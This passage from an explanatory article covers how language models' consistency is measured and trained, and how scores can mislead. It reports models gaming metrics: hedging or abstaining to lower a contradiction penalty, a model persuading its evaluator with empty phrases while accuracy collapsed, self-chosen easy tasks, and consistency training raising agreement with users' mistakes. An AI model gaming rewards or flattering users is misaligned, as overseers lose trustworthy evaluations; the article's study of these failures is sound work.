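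The most dependable remedy is to check a random sample of the model's stable answers against outside sources. If 12 of 100 are wrong, the estimated error rate among all its stable answers is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 20%.

### Four ways to get a low penalty

The simplest way for a model to avoid incoherence between a claim and its opposite is to give both a probability of 50%. A calibration test on such pairs won't expose this, because exactly half of the statements are true. The conditional check will expose it, and so will an AUROC of 0.5 or a Brier score no better than 0.25.

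A second way is to hedge every answer, which reduces the number of confident contradictions to zero while the total stays the same. Dividing by the total weight of all pairs removes part of this advantage, as in the earlier comparison of two denominators. The most direct companion measure is the share of hedged answers among questions the model always gets right. If the penalty falls while this share rises from 10% to 80%, the model has become less useful.

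A model can also avoid contradictions by abstaining, which lowers its coverage, the share of questions it answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) shows why accuracy on answered questions is not enough. After researchers trained a model on legal questions, the share of responses containing an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Accuracy on answered questions rose from 55.6% to 65.7%, but accuracy over all questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model was not rewarded for consistency, and it may have run out of space before answering rather than learned to abstain.

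A similar fall in coverage would nearly eliminate the contradiction penalty. If a model answers 10.9% of the time and its abstentions are independent, only about 12 of every 1,000 pairs contain two answers. If it always abstains on the same questions, 109 pairs do. An assessor who divides the contradictions by all 1,000 pairs would see a large improvement in either case.

The fourth way is to hold one view with complete certainty. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The probabilities that follow from this are all coherent, so no bettor can guarantee a profit against the forecaster. An assessor can detect the problem by measuring accuracy or the Brier score, which reaches its worst value of 1 when a forecast is certain and wrong. If the outcomes aren't known yet, disagreement with other models can be a warning. The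 assessor can also supply relevant evidence and see whether the model changes its answer.

### What happened when a forecaster corrected itself

Paleka and colleagues' ArbitrageForecaster corrects a model's forecasts without retraining the model. When it receives a question, it writes a related one, such as the opposite, and gets the model's probability for each. It then replaces them with the coherent probabilities that a trader would move them to under the arbitrage metric. For pair D in the earlier table (0.95 for P and 0.30 for not-P), it would answer 0.87 for P.

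The answers can still be incoherent after this correction. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The correction changes the first answer to about 0.55 and the second to about 0.65, because it compares each with a different rewording. The researchers therefore repeated the correction up to four times, feeding the corrected forecasts back in.

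Using GPT-4o mini, the researchers optimised forecasts for coherence on opposites, paraphrases, both together, or a rule that links a forecast to how it would change with new evidence. Coherence improved on the checks they optimised for, most of all on opposites, but the gains did not reliably extend to other checks or to accuracy.

This is compatible with the earlier proof that removing incoherence from a pair improves its Brier score. The proof applies to the average over P and not-P, so the forecast for P alone can get worse. Making the two forecasts agree adds no information about the event, and the guaranteed gain is small. For a gap of 0.10, it is only 0.0025, which would be hard to detect among a few hundred forecasts.

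### Training models to be consistent

Retraining could have larger effects than correcting answers afterwards, because it changes the model itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency across related questions. In one version of their proposal, training maximises

ordinary training objective + λ × average consistency

where a pair of answers scores 0 if it is consistent and −1 if it is not, and λ sets how much consistency matters. If developers left out the first term, a model that always gave the same empty reply would get the highest possible score. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that models may become too cautious and recommend combining the two terms. They also cite a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made some experimental models more likely to agree with users' mistaken views.

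*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives an example of rewarding agreement alone. Researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. When training collapsed, the model mostly gave the same letter for different questions. If the right answers were spread evenly over the ten letters, this would give about 10% accuracy with no contradictions.

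A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented the collapse. In one set of runs, every model collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times the predicted threshold, and none did at about 1.2 times. The experiment used a small model and single-letter answers, so it shows that such a collapse can happen but not how often it would happen in a commercial model.

Including some questions with known answers can also help. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers rewarded a model when an evaluator judged its solutions to be correct. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to persuade the evaluator with empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Giving the evaluator the right answers for just 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The model was rewarded for approval rather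 than consistency, but known answers would probably help in consistency training for the same reason.

The model shouldn't choose its own test questions. *KnowRL* (2025) rewarded a model for judging consistently which tasks it could do. The model began to write tasks that were too simple or too complex, because it was easy to judge those consistently. The researchers had to filter out repetitive tasks and those containing certain keywords.

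Training on confidence has produced more favourable results. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to state a confidence close to the CogConf score, with a bonus for right answers. The table gives averages for two sets of questions similar to the training questions.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
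| Llama 3 8B | 26.5% | 7.5% | 69.8% | 70.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.3% | 7.8% | 69.6% | 69.5% |

Training the models to match sampling accuracy alone left calibration errors of 10.2% and 14.8%, so distinguishing stable errors from scattered ones seems to have helped. But accuracy hardly changed, and better calibration does not necessarily mean fewer contradictions, as with the earlier example of training a model to add matching hedges.

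BeliefBank and ConCoRD raised accuracy when they repaired conflicts between answers, but they also added rules or relations between statements, which could provide information the individual answers lacked.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest rewarding models during training for reducing the profit a bettor could guarantee from a set of related forecasts, but they have not tested this. The correlation of 0.91 they found between coherence and accuracy might not hold after such training. A model can currently be coherent because it forecasts well, but one trained to reduce the profit could get the same score by becoming dogmatic.

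### Comparing a model before and after training

The companion measures matter most when a developer reports that training has reduced the penalty. In the invented example below, a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions twice. The other columns show four versions of the model after training, all with the same number of confident contradictions.

| | Before training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
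|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident contradictions | 30 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All contradictions | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Questions answered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Answers with a hedge | 15% | 15% | 15% | 85% | 15% |
| Right answers out of 2,000 | 1,600 | 1,630 | 1,570 | 1,600 | 970 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer twice | 175 | 180 | 210 | 175 | 110 |

Only version 1 gives more right answers than the original. Version 2 resolved most of its contradictions in favour of the wrong answer, version 3 hedges almost everything, and version 4 declines to answer 40% of the questions. Even version 1 has slightly more stable errors than the original, because five of the 40 contradictions it resolved became consistent wrong answers.

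The assessor should run this comparison on questions and types of check that the developer did not use in training. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training, or having another model look for checks that the forecaster is likely to fail. The assessor still needs the labelled questions with either method, because version 2 could pass any number of new consistency checks and still be wrong more often than the original.
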